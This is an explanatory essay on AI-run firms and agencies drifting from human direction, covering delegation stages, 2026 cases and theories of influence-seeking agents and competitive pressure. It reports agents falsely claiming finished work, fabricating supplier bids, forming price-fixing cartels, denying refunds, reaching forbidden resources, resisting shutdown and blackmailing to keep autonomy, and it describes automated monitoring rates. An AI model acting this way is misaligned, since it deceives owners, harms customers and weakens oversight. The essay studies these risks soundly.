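# AI-run firms, bureaucracies and militaries drifting from human direction

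## From AI tools to organizations run by AI

Companies, government agencies and armed forces already use artificial intelligence for many individual tasks. In an AI-run organization, AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as email, code or payments) would do most of the work and make most of the management decisions. The worry is that such an organization could come to pursue goals that no responsible human chose, while the people formally in charge kept their titles, meetings and votes. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown a large organization of this kind in operation, so analysis of the risk relies on theory, human history, simulations and a few very small businesses.

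A hypothetical company that leases and repairs hospital beds shows how a firm run by AI could drift from human direction. Its founders meant it to serve small rural hospitals at a modest profit. Five human directors meet every quarter, and below them AI agents set prices, order parts, hire repair contractors and write the directors' briefing papers. Over three years, the pricing agents find that long contracts with big-city hospital chains earn more, and the scheduling agents send repair crews where the contracts are largest. A rural hospital now waits nine days for a repair that used to take two. The briefing papers report average customer satisfaction weighted by revenue, so rural hospitals barely affect the figure. The directors still formally choose a plan at each meeting, but they choose from a handful drafted by the AI managers, all of which assume the big contracts.

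Human direction is the power of the responsible humans to set an organization's goals, learn what it does, and change or stop it. These directors have lost most of that power, although nobody took it from them. They choose goals from a list that somebody else wrote, and they learn only what the AI managers put in the papers. They have the legal right to dismiss the whole management system, but no employee knows how to run the firm without it, and the contracts would lapse before anyone learned how. The directors hold nominal authority, a legal right to decide that no longer affects what happens. Real authority, which is effective control over a decision regardless of who holds the legal right to it, has passed to the AI managers. Economists have modelled this split in human firms.

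An organization has drifted when it persistently pursues something that the humans responsible for it did not choose and would not accept if informed. If the directors heard about the nine-day wait and decided that they preferred the city business anyway, the company would not have drifted, though it should have told them it was changing its plans. A pricing error that someone corrects within a week is not drift either, because it does not last.

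Drift and nominal authority usually occur together in stories like this one, but either can occur without the other. A board with full power over its company may let the company drift because it isn't paying attention. Another board may have no real power over managers who happen to do exactly what it would want, which leaves it no way to correct them if they change.

Not everything that goes wrong in an AI-run company is drift. If the agents had kept sending crews to the rural hospitals but ordered the wrong parts, so that the beds stayed broken, that would have been poor performance in pursuit of the right goal. Ordinary delegation is not drift either. No board reads every invoice, and this does no harm as long as directors can find out what their managers do and reverse it. And if a majority owner had told the agents to drop the rural hospitals and keep the matter out of the papers, the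 company would have been under human direction all along. Such misuse may well do more damage than drift, but the remedy is to restrain the owner, and drift has no equivalent remedy because no one is directing the company.

The same vocabulary fits a ministry or an army, with ministers and legislators, or lawful commanders, in the place of the directors.

### Six stages of delegation

Few companies would hand everything to AI at once. The table shows a rough sequence, from AI as a tool to AI as the whole organization.

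| Stage | Who sets the goals | Who sees the results | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: a spell-checker, a sales forecast | The user, at each use | The user, at once | The user, by not using it |
| Assistant: drafts a letter or some code on request | The user, request by request | The user, who reads each draft before acting on it | The user, by throwing the draft away |
| Worker: carries a task of hours or days to its end | A human manager, in a brief; the agent chooses the steps | The manager, mostly at the end | The manager or an automated monitor, if either notices in time |
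| Manager: divides work among other agents and checks it | Human executives set targets; the AI manager sets the tasks | The AI manager sees the work; humans see its reports | The executives, usually by halting a whole unit |
| Executive: proposes strategy, budgets and hiring | The AI executive drafts them; an owner or board approves | The board, through papers that AI agents prepare | The board or owner, who must then run the firm some other way |
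| Whole organization | AI systems, within the law and the firm's charter | Other AI systems; humans mainly from outside, as customers, auditors or courts | Whoever holds the legal right, if it still has any effect |

The right-hand column formally changes least, because a human can stop the work at nearly every stage. But stopping it loses more at later stages, from a minute's work when a draft is discarded to the whole company when its management is. The middle column changes earlier and less noticeably. People stop watching the steps at the worker stage, and at the manager stage they read a summary instead of seeing the work itself.

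How high an AI agent can rise in a firm depends partly on how long it can work without help. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites a measurement by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tests could measure. That is ample for the worker stage but short of the months over which an executive's decisions play out.

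A real firm will also be at several stages at once, because management consists of different jobs. A small company that cannot afford a project manager may find an agent good enough to allocate tasks and keep a project on schedule, long before anyone would trust an agent to set strategy.

### The automated corporation of 2041

That last point comes from a reader's comment on *Looking back from 2041*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that gives the fullest account of the late stages. The essay is a scenario written as a history, told from 2041, of how corporations came to run largely without people. It closes with a disclaimer that this is one way things might go, not a prediction.

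The change begins in the mid to late 2020s, when workers consult AI systems every day and companies collect data on what the workers want from each task. Managers then reorganize work so that it is easier to automate, and route more and more of it through these new processes. Most of the AI systems are specialized and run briefly, and few resemble the long-lived digital employees of science fiction. By the early to mid 2030s, firms are using AI to advise on what to automate next. Human experts at first monitor this process closely to catch errors. Later, firms automate the monitoring too, and people make only the high-level decisions about how the workflows fit together. Many firms that held back from automating fail because they cannot compete on price.

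In the scenario, the first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and do not do very well, and their human boards have to act as managers. A few years later, many companies have a human board, some human staff in jobs that suit humans, and effectively no humans in between. Nearly every country still legally requires human directors, but the people in these "human-required" posts increasingly let AI systems do much or all of the job. By 2041, AI systems propose the business case for most new companies and build their core systems. A tiny fraction of companies are not under human control even in theory.

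In this scenario, people end up with only nominal authority through a series of steps that each save money. Nobody revolts or acts maliciously, and no board ever votes to give up control of its company. The directors of the bed company could have reached their position in exactly this way.

*Looking back from 2041* describes a scenario in which automated firms, on average, cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced. But unethical and sometimes illegal practices get built into their systems and repeated at scale. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make providers of management software liable, and the big providers improve their conduct. Small providers then sell inferior, unscrupulous services to firms that want them, and go bankrupt when a client's lawbreaking is discovered. By the definitions above, much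 of this is misuse by owners rather than drift. In some countries nearly all firms run on the same management software, so a single event might trigger errors in all of them at once.

None of this is evidence that the future will go this way. A second reader objected that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the automated corporation could be out of date almost as soon as it appears. Events have also already diverged from the scenario in one respect. Very small businesses with an AI agent as chief executive were operating by 2026, six years before such businesses appear as gimmicks in the scenario, and they rely on the kind of long-running agent that is still science fiction there.

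### Where delegation stood in late 2026

The best-documented large case is Anthropic's research staff. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in which the research institute Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and at level 5 there is no human in the loop.

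Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and nothing Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

"Leads" is a strong word for this. In the table's terms, the AI is a worker, or at most a junior manager, because people write the prompt and supervise the work. The jump is also easy to misread, because with so much of the work at level 3 or higher, a moderate improvement in the model may have moved many tasks past the threshold at once.

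Claude also did the grading. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 items. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

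Outsiders have limited ability to check what happens inside AI companies. METR had unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

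The same measurements cover who sees the results and who can stop the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Mint reports. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so roughly one transcript in one or two million reaches a person this way. Researchers see what their own agents hand in, but machines already do most of the checking of how the agents behave, even though Anthropic's agents are only at the worker stage.

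Anthropic expects humans to keep setting the direction for now. Of the futures it sketched in June, it places itself in one where they still do and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic also reported that human review of code had become the new bottleneck. In the 2041 scenario, firms begin to automate code review at about this point.

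Andon Labs is much further along the table, with far less at stake. The start-up installed an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend, and within about a year had moved on to AI-run shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement as of June. A lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO", and agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. A café in Sweden passed a labour inspection.

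Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says its AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers. That is true of their daily operations but less true of the rest. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent named Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has promised that, "for now", nobody's livelihood will depend on an AI's judgment alone.

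A trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists illustrates the difference between poor performance and drift from human direction. The journalists asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. This was poor performance, since Vendo pursued the right goals throughout. The false records matter more than the late delivery, because an owner who relied on them would have lost sight of what the business was doing. One journalist also told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. But the journalist was not its owner, and an agent that surrendered a business to any customer who asked would serve human direction poorly. A better test would be the same request from Andon Labs. Petersson finds that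 the agents do best in the simplest businesses. He guesses that AI could fully replace a company like Walmart in two years and one in health care in five, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast because he sells such agents.

The most ambitious attempt is by Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders sold an earlier AI company, Maluuba, to Microsoft in 2017. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Skyfall announced plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, let its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double the revenue within six months. The founders expected the business to have at most five employees, and any staff would get a "generous departure package", according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). Co-founder Sam Pasupalak conceded in the same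 interview that AI could not take over the human relationships in a business.

By November Skyfall AI owned three businesses instead of one. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports results the company shared. One business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, another's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to judge. In its press release, Skyfall AI says the second business has stabilized after five years of decline, which may be fair. The release also says the first business grew 2.3 times "over the last quarter", but the AI had been running it for "over two months", so some of the growth may date from before the AI took over. There are no revenue figures in dollars, and Skyfall AI owns the businesses, made the AI and supplied the numbers. It has set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups.

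Skyfall AI calls its system, Steve, the world's first AI chief executive, though its permissions are more modest than that title suggests. A human owner sets the goals, and what the company calls a policy engine checks each proposed action against rules about the kind of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. The engine then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but decide on larger ones herself. On paper, the owner stays in control, and Steve is closer to the manager stage than to the executive one.

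But Steve also rewrites parts of itself. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same job back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to do it. Steve changed its own set-up so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. Skyfall AI says that all such changes must stay within the owner's limits. But the policy engine contains both rules the owner set and rules the system learned over time, and the company does not explain who approves a learned rule before it takes effect. If nobody does, the owner's limits could shift without the owner deciding to change them.

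## Misaligned agents or misaligned incentives

The hospital-bed company lost its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. The general argument that AI-run organizations will tend to drift in this way rests on four premises:

1. Competition rewards organizations that hand more of their work and decisions to AI.
2. The AI agents, or the incentives they work under, depart from what the responsible humans want.
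3. Those humans cannot see the departure, or cannot correct it.
4. The organization keeps its money and legal standing anyway.

The argument depends on all four. If directors notice a problem and fix it, the company does not stay off course for long, and if it goes bankrupt, it stops altogether.

### How strong are the premises?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that competition rewards delegation. A firm can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions apply to people but not to AI systems. Once firms expect AI to take over some kind of work, they also stop training people to do it, which makes AI more likely to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that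 give it up.

All this assumes that AI agents can run a business well, which in 2025 they mostly couldn't. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company's agents struggled with long-term planning, and none made a meaningful profit even with regular help from staff. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in a simulated coffee trade, where each model ran a roasting firm for 90 days alongside five other AI-run firms. Three of the eight earned less than a simple rule-based program, but the best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged a net income of $15,925 against the program's $3,163. Competition will still favour delegation even if most agents are poor managers, because any firm can rent the best one. No human managers took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether a firm would gain by replacing them.

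Companies that build or use AI agents don't always manage to make them obey. The second premise also looks doubtful at first because these companies have strong commercial reasons to try. But Crosman, in *AI agents are going rogue. Here’s what banks can do about it*, describes how a firewall at Alibaba flagged security violations on servers where the company was training new agents. Some agents had tried to reach internal resources they weren't supposed to use, and others were mining cryptocurrency. Commercial pressure will probably reduce faults that a firewall or an annoyed customer can detect, but it will do much less about faults that are harder to notice, such as a briefing paper that barely mentions rural hospitals. The premise also doesn't depend on disobedience, because an obedient agent will pursue a badly chosen target all the more effectively.

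AI agents ought to be easier to watch than human employees because they work through computers, which can record every message and action. But Segram's *Do you know who pays if your AI agent goes rogue* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only about one organization in five kept a real-time inventory of its agents. Organizations can't safely rely on the agents' own reports instead. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer system showed otherwise.

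A careful firm could fix its record-keeping, but undoing the delegation may be harder. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people hand their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other workforce to fall back on, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. His claim is about a whole economy. For a single firm in 2026, it is the weakest part of the argument, because the owners of today's small AI-run businesses can still close them or hire people.

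Finally, criminal law may not stop a company that has gone badly wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm*, American and English courts can convict a company of a crime only through a person with a guilty mind. In the United States that person can be any employee acting within the job for the company's benefit, and in England it must be a senior manager, so an AI agent doesn't qualify in either country. Customers can also leave or sue, but a drifted company may give its paying customers no reason to do either, as with the big-city hospital chains that are delighted with their beds.

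### Agents with the wrong goals

The second premise covers two quite different explanations of drift. On one of them, the fault lies in the AI agents themselves.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how agents with the wrong goals could come to staff an institution. Developers train an AI system by trying out a huge number of variations and keeping those that score well. A variation that seeks influence for its own sake and understands its situation will also score well, because good performance earns it more responsibility. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a system that wants to do the job. Further screening may not help, because if a company gives more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking one.

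Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, so influence-seeking could be common. But training changes a system in small steps, so developers might get one that roughly does the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would arise by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

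Leaders could lose control without violence. Christiano suggests that as armies and bureaucracies automate, their leaders may one day find that they have only nominal authority. A general might issue an order and see nothing happen. When he tried to respond, his response would have to go through the same automated system, and it would fail as well.

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on a cruder kind of disloyalty. The researchers had AI models work as autonomous agents in simulated companies and set up conflicts between an agent's goal and the company's changing direction. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Agentic misalignment* (2025) that agents resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage to achieve their assigned goals or preserve their autonomy. Because the dilemmas were artificial, the experiments showed that models of that generation could behave this way, but not how often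 they would in ordinary work. An agent that blackmails a manager to finish its assigned task is also rather different from Christiano's patient influence-seeker, because it is still following an old instruction after its employer has changed course. The agents that acted to protect their own autonomy come closer to what he feared.

Misconduct has not disappeared in later models. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* described a simulation in which Claude Opus 5 ran a vending-machine business for a year. It finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but it fabricated bids from suppliers.

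### Loyal agents in a bad system

Andrew Critch argued in March 2021 that the system as a whole could fail even if every agent worked faithfully for its employer. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. They trade too fast for human banks, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave no paper trail for auditors. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them happy. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. Eventually industry uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

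Critch tells three versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate rather than fall behind. All three end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the group still gets there even if one person wanders off or different people take the lead. On this view, correcting a single company would do little good, and Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving the AI systems.

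His story doesn't isolate the effect of competition as cleanly as he intends, because he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque sets of parameters left over from early training, which sounds a lot like agents with the wrong goals. A simulation by researchers at the Wharton School and Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is a purer case. Fortune (2025) reports that their AI trading agents fixed prices in a simulated market for their collective profit. Each agent made money for its owner at the expense of everyone else in the market.

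Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why replacing human workers with loyal AI systems might make institutions serve people less well. Companies and governments serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human workers. Labour has received about 60% of national income in the United States for more than a century. Workers have influence because they can spend their wages and can strike when a firm needs them. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence shrink, even when every AI system does exactly what its designer intended.

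A loyal AI chief executive could see the danger of its company drifting from human direction at least as clearly as the directors could, and it would presumably warn them. But the directors may have asked it not to. Every consultation slows the company down, so they instruct the AI to act first and report less. It obeys, and makes a growing number of compromises that they would have disliked.

This answer is incomplete, because an executive that keeps its board content while moving steadily away from what the board wants is itself misaligned by any ordinary standard. If the executive instead warns the board, and the board carries on because any company that slowed down alone would lose out to competitors, that would be a serious problem for society. But the company would not have drifted in the sense used here, because informed humans chose its course, however reluctantly.

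Much depends on how far loyalty to humans puts a firm at a disadvantage. Suppose the average firm reinvests 99% of its income, while a loyal firm reinvests 95% and pays the rest to its human owners, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. By the time the average firm has grown 10,000-fold, the loyal one has grown about 6,900-fold, losing less than a third of its relative size. Paying people therefore sets a firm back only slightly, but waiting for them may set it back more if a rival can make thousands of decisions while a board reads one paper.

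Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios extrapolate from the technology and leave out the social mechanisms that would shape its use. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so in their scenario society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects opponents of AI to organize, and others to organize against them. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, and the trend could stall or reverse.

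These accounts do include some opposition. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and culture. In one of Critch's versions, citizens demand a shutdown and governments find that it would take a civil war. But it is much less clear why opposition would have failed years earlier, when stopping was still easy, and Jedlička is right about that. His critique applies less to drift in a single company, because the public may never hear about the rural hospitals.

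### Changing the agents or changing the incentives

Wrong goals and bad incentives can lead to the same neglect of hospitals, so the harm alone doesn't show which is responsible. An experiment might show which by replacing the agents while keeping the incentives, then restoring the original agents and changing the incentives.

| Do new agents stop the harm? | Do new incentives stop it? | Likely cause | Remedy |
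|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agents' goals or dispositions | Retrain or replace the agents |
| No | Yes | Targets, rewards or competition | Change the targets, or the rules for the whole market if competition dictates them |
| Yes | Yes | The two in combination | Either change works; making both guards against one of them failing |
| No | No | Something neither trial touched, such as a flaw all the agents share | Restrict what the agents may do until someone finds the cause |

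The test can mislead. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the new agents may have the same fault as the old ones. An influence-seeking agent might also recognize the change of incentives as a test and behave well until it was over, and investigators would then wrongly blame the incentives.

A study of AI agents under profit pressure, by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard with Andon Labs, is a good test case. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, twenty commercial AI models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to maximize profit and no instructions about ethics or the law. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and paid $2 a day to operate plus a fee for the text it processed. Some agents worked alone, while others competed in groups of four and could email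 their rivals.

The agents found suppliers and negotiated prices, and Soltes says the best of them did so about as well as a good business graduate. They also denied refunds by passing off defects as normal variation, and invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate.

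*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured how often emails between competing agents were misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Of 2,583 emails from 20 runs of the same simulation, using 13 models, 12.6% were misaligned, and every run had some. An AI judge classified the emails, while software checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Judges from two other model families produced similar results.

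Changing the agents affected the rate of misaligned emails but did not eliminate them. The rate varied widely between senders, and in about a quarter of cases an agent sent none all year. However, the more profitable models were no more or less misaligned than the others.

Misalignment also varied with circumstances. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. From the average of 12.6%, either increase would correspond to a chance of roughly 19%. Li and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The Harvard team noticed something similar in the agents' reasoning logs. Agents that had once weighed refund requests carefully began to dismiss most of them, often unread, to save on the cost of thinking.

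*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) includes a pricing test that changed the profit target itself, which neither of the other two studies did. Agents told to maximize profit had an average profit gain of 0.202, on a measure usually defined so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Agents told to maximize profit and avoid collusion averaged 0.000.

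*CoffeeBench* runs the opposite test, changing the agents while keeping the incentives the same. Sugiura and colleagues gave two rival coffee roasters the same revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time when it ran the other firm, while several other models often accepted.

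Together, these results fit the third row of the table, where either change can stop the harm. The evidence is patchy because the results come from different simulations and no study ran both halves of the test on the same firms. If the diagnosis is right, the easiest remedy is to tell the agents what they must not do. That works for price-fixing, which everyone knows about, but the bed company's directors would have had to forbid a revenue-weighted average before anyone had thought of using one.

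Some owners may also prefer to leave the instruction out. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes an experiment in which 95% of participants reported die rolls truthfully when they did it themselves, but only about 75% did when they gave a machine rules for reporting. A manager who asks an AI agent for profit and doesn't ask how it is made may get price-fixing without having to request it. If he would have welcomed it, that is misuse rather than drift. Soltes suggests holding managers responsible for what the AI agents they oversee do, which would give the managers a reason to check. He concedes that much of the saving from AI disappears if a human has to review every decision, and a firm that pays for the review must still compete with firms that don't.

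## Corporations and states as misaligned superintelligences

Several writers have argued that corporations and states are already misaligned superintelligences, meaning systems that are far more capable than any one person and whose goals depart from what people want. Companies, for example, put profit ahead of people long before they had AI agents. If these writers are right, an AI-run firm would be a new version of a familiar problem, and centuries of experience with company law, elections and strikes would be a guide to handling it.

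Corporations and states resemble misaligned superintelligences more than one might expect. Boeing can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone. A state can outlive its founders by centuries, replacing its officials one at a time and carrying on much as before. Both kinds of organization can also end up serving purposes that hardly any of their members would have chosen.

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but all share the underlying goal of bringing in revenue. Companies that bring in too little go bankrupt or are bought by bigger ones. A company usually earns its money by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it does better by changing its surroundings. Carmakers,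 in his example, needed roads, fuel and laws that favoured driving over trams and buses, and they paid lobbyists to get those laws. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, they sustain a system that Stross says kills about 1.25 million people a year, though presumably nobody in those industries wants the deaths.

Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that corporations lack insight, the ability to notice that one has got carried away in pursuit of a goal. The people inside a corporation have this ability, but the corporation acts as if they didn't. He suspected that technology billionaires fear an AI that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. Boing Boing (2017) found the same idea in Stross's talk, and described the billionaires as afraid of businesses they only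 "nominally command".

The idea is much older for states. In *The Handover*, David Runciman (2023) traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man whose moving parts are people. Hobbes wanted this machine to work even if a fool was in charge. Runciman points out that the state in this account is superhuman only in what it can do, and is no cleverer than its members.

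Corporations also fall short of superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it. According to AISafety.info, he distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks much faster than people, from quality superintelligence, which thinks better, and collective superintelligence, which combines many minds. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any existing group of people.

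Some people find the analogy reassuring. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations, together with their computers, already count as intelligent because they have preferences and great power to satisfy them. It also reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought organizations were less versatile than humans.

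In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts that corporations resemble misaligned superintelligences. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denies that the resemblance is evidence against the danger from AI. Fusion reactors resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion reactors and that engineers will never build one. Several readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to disprove anything about AI. They may well be right about Chiang, but Alexander's point still holds against anyone who feels reassured about AI because we have survived corporations so far.

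### Where an AI-run firm would differ

In the January 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, host Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google staffed and run entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right.

Most of the differences Patel describes come from copying. Google could run a million copies of an AI engineer as good as its best, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why an exceptional company doesn't clone itself and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied.

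Copying makes an AI-run firm more dangerous than a human-run one, because copies of an agent share its faults. Suppose a hospital-bed company's scheduling agent wrongly stops sending crews to rural hospitals. If the company runs forty copies of that agent, all of them will stop together, whereas a few of forty human schedulers would probably keep sending crews out of habit or stubbornness. The company could repair all forty copies overnight, but only after somebody had noticed the fault.

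Patel also expects AI-run firms to have much greater unity of purpose. *The UFAI among us*, an early online essay on the analogy, observes that human corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but pass it up badly. A human chief executive relies on filtered reports, whereas Patel's central AI would learn directly from everything its copies had seen. The copies would share its aims, so the firm would have no employees who put their own interests first. In this respect an AI-run firm could be safer than a human one, since many corporate scandals begin with a manager hiding losses or chasing a bonus.

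An AI-run firm may be less harmonious in practice. Two of the agents in Skyfall AI's Steve kept handing the same job back and forth until the system reorganized itself. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, warn that adding specialized agents creates more ways for them to miscoordinate, and that agents don't keep consistently to their assigned roles over long exchanges. Patel concedes in a footnote that the conflict between shareholders and executives would get worse, because the AI executives would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Unity therefore protects owners from disloyal employees but leaves them more exposed to drift, because if their wishes never reached the top, the firm would pursue the wrong goal and nobody inside would resist.

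An AI-run firm's speed makes it more dangerous than an ordinary corporation. A large corporation gets through an enormous amount of work in a day, but each decision still waits for the slowest person who has to approve it, and governments sometimes keep up with corporations only because of these delays. AI agents remove much of the waiting. The automated monitor on Anthropic's internal platform already checks far more decisions than any board could. An AI-run firm's agents would still have to wait for a factory to be built or a court to hear a case.

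Hiring more people improves the quality of a company's best ideas surprisingly little. Suppose people's ideas for solving a problem have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best idea from 100 people will then average about 125, and the best from 1,000 people about 132, so having ten times as many people adds only seven points. Even this gain assumes that everyone thinks independently and that managers always recognize the best idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

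An AI system has no such ceiling in principle. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive alone, so that it could simulate years of market dynamics before choosing a strategy. But the best negotiators in Soltes's vending-machine simulations only matched a good business graduate. So in the quality of its ideas, an AI-run firm is about as dangerous as a human corporation for now. It would become more dangerous if its strategists proposed plans that the directors couldn't judge.

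I would expect dependence on human workers to matter more than any of these, and so, it seems, would Runciman.

Runciman writes that states and corporations have always depended to some extent on the people in them, but thinking machines may change that. Today almost every order needs a person to carry it out, and that person can refuse, go slow or talk to a journalist. An AI-run firm would lose most of this check, which would make it more dangerous. The loss would be worse in a state, because it can order arrests and wars, and its citizens can't take their business elsewhere as a firm's customers can.

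An AI-run firm that sells to the public still needs customers, so in this respect it is no more dangerous than a human-run one. The exception is a firm that trades mainly with other automated firms, as in Critch's production web. An AI-run firm could also still fail. Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a life span of 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017, largely because companies buy one another. Patel likewise expects profit and loss to keep disciplining automated firms, but that discipline would not have corrected the bed company, which was profitable.

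The law constrains an AI-run firm less than an ordinary one, though not in every way. Courts can't imprison an AI executive, and responsibility is harder to assign because an outside supplier helps run the firm. But a fine costs both kinds of firm the same, and both can lobby for friendlier rules. Xian and colleagues compare who sets goals and who oversees the work. In an ordinary company, management sets the goals and directors provide oversight. In a system of AI agents, the user or the provider sets the goals and the platform's creators provide oversight.

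Investigators could ask a preserved copy of an agent the same question as often as they liked, and it couldn't plead a failing memory. They would lose some of this advantage if agents communicated as Patel expects, by exchanging internal representations directly instead of writing messages that people can read.

### Forty years of cigarettes

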